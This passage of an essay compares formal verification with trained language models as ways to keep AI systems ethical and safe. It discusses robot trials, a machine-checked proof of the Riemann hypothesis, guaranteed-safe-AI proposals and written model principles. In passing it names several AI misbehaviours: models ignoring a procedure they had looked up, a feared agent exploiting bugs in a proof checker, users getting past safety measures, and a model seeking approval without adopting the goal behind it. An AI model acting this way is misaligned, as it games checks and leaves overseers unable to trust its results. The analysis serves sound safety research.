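| Completed the task | 47% | 83% | 100% |

OntoAgent's perfect score means little, because the researchers used its own behaviour as the standard and had written its procedures for tasks like this. Some of the standards are also debatable. For example, models lost marks for reading the engine's service log before suggesting causes from general knowledge, though a human mechanic might well read the log first.

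The procedure given to the models explicitly required the robot to know the part's features and location before moving. Claude Opus 4.6 looked up this procedure in 80% of its trials and never followed it. With the procedures, the models expressed uncertainty in 93% of trials instead of 43%, but they made up just as many facts.

Oruganti and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the architecture of language models and that symbolic systems should make the final decisions. Sixty trials of one task are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, especially as the written procedures raised the completion rate from 47% to 83% and newer models have since appeared. A few lines of ordinary code could also stop the robot from setting off until someone had described the part. Oruganti and colleagues object that adding such checks one by one amounts to rebuilding a system like theirs. But a designer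 who needs ten checks can write them without building a whole ontology. The researchers also admit that writing the procedures in English took about as much expertise as entering them in OntoAgent, so using English doesn't remove the work of deciding what a robot needs to know.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have combined learned models with logical checking far more successfully. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If true, this would put the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

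According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis in August 2026, though it improved a known result about how many of the zeros lie on the line. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and there was no conventional paper.

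Within a day, the experts who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for doing so:

1. The formula they compared it with really does state the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. What the code proves is exactly that formula.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

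The first and third rule out a valid proof of the wrong thing, like the one about Ann. The formula was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another check, which found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein also checked a version of about 76,000 lines that appeared five days later.

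Checking programs can have faults too. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a number of bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner hasn't seen one do so unprompted. In response, he created a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

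None of these checks depends on how Claude found the proof. A learned system can guess, make thousands of false starts and keep no record of its reasons, and a proof that passes is still certain. This helps logicists with an old obstacle, which is that theorem provers get stuck. In 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues needed people to help when that happened, and a learned model could now do much of that work.

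But people can no longer rely on reading the proof, as Bringsjord and colleagues wanted a robot's overseers to do. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, drafted with the help of AI, runs to 265 pages and still rests on thirteen assumptions that it states in ordinary mathematical terms but doesn't fully prove. Mathematicians can be sure that the hypothesis is true long before they understand why. A hospital might accept a robot's proof without understanding it, provided its staff understood the statement it proved.

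That statement is where ethics differs most from mathematics. Number theorists agree about what the Riemann hypothesis states, and a few lines of Lean express it. No comparable formula expresses "The robot treats its patients well", and ethicists would disagree about any proposed one. The premises in ethics can also change within minutes, while the whole Riemann proof rests on three fixed axioms. A proof that the robot may sedate Ann depends on who is in the bed, what the doctor wrote and whether Ann has changed her mind.

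Some rules outside mathematics do suit this kind of proof. According to Lean's website, Amazon uses the language to verify Cedar, its system for writing rules about who may access which data and services. Amazon's engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar, then test that the real software behaves like the model. Like an ethical code, Cedar is used to define what is permitted, but the facts it needs are already in a computer, and its users can say exactly what they want to allow.

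### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proof to powerful AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or at least gives an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

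This resembles the 2006 method for robots, with formulas about the ward as the world model and the ethical code as the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues, however, allow for uncertainty and don't require the system itself to use logic. A neural network could propose a treatment, and the verifier would check the proposal without knowing how the network had reached it. This check works for a rule against causing harm, but not for the doctrine of double effect, which requires knowing what the machine intends.

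Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't give enough assurance. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper also compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison supports having a theory, but the engineers' theory described steel and loads, which are far easier to model than a ward full of people.

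The most obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε. Then the system stays safe with a probability of at least

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is 0.001, this comes to 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula gives a lower limit, so the true figure may be much better, but a 37% guarantee would hardly be enough for a hospital. And ε has to come from observation, so the guarantee depends partly on the kind of evidence it was meant to replace.

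They suggest handling people, whose behaviour no readable model can predict closely, by listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in each case. A robot carrying a syringe would have to be safe whether the patient lies still, sits up or grabs its arm. This works well for a few possibilities. But if the list includes every movement a patient could make, the robot may never be able to prove that giving an injection is safe.

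Their second reply is that an AI system capable of endangering humanity would have to plan reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a system needs to predict the results of only one working plan to cause a disaster, while a verifier has to cover every plan the system might try in order to rule disaster out. The dangerous system's model might also be impossible for people to read or audit.

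Their third and best reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can read such a model and notice, for example, that it assumes patients never swap beds. This is a good reason to build world models, but a weaker reason to call the result guaranteed because, as Fetzer objected, the real machine may not behave like the model.

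Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. Defining "never give harmful advice" would require a detailed account of what the advice might lead to. Forbidding only advice the system *believes* to be harmful would require a reliable way to find out what it believes. They rank possible specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would capture everything people might want in every context. Level 3 consists of hand-written rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions, and engineers already write these routinely.

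### Teaching a machine written principles

At level 2 on the same scale, the specification is in natural language and a black-box AI system interprets it. This fairly describes the principles that AI companies now write for their models. OpenAI publishes its principles in the Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement, explains that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI sets some firm limits and keeps the models under human oversight, but it has dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. It is also exploring ways to train models to understand the reasons for the principles.

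Principles like these can cover cases that nobody wrote a formula for. The smart home that followed the doctrine of double effect refused to evacuate anyone from a fire because turning on the lights used electricity. A language model with a general instruction to minimise harm would be very unlikely to make that mistake. It would also distinguish a robot that stops to ask a doctor about a dose from one that delays treatment to save money. Logicists would have to write each of these distinctions into the code.

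The principles come with no proof that the model will follow them. Training rewards a model for outputs that its trainers approve of, and Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a system can learn to get the approval without adopting the goal behind it. Companies can test for this, but tests cover only the cases that someone tries. HARMONIC's results are also a warning, although they concern instructions that the models looked up rather than principles they learned in training.

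The two approaches also differ when principles conflict. Suppose a patient refuses a drug that she badly needs. Respect for her agency favours leaving her alone, while minimising harm favours persuading her to take it. If a formal code required both, a theorem prover could find the contradiction before the robot met a patient, and the overseers would have to decide which principle took priority. A trained model will do something reasonable in most such cases, but its designers can't predict exactly what, and a slightly different description of the patient might change its response.

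A designer can combine these approaches. A trained model could talk to patients and decide what they need, while a small verified program controlled the drug pump and blocked any dose above the doctor's limit. The program would need only the limit and the pump's own records, so the proof of its safety would depend on a few facts that staff could easily check. Even if the model made a mistake or someone lied to it, the pump would not give an overdose as long as the limit was right and the hardware worked. But the program would not prevent the model from leaving a patient in pain, because it would allow any dose below the limit, including none.
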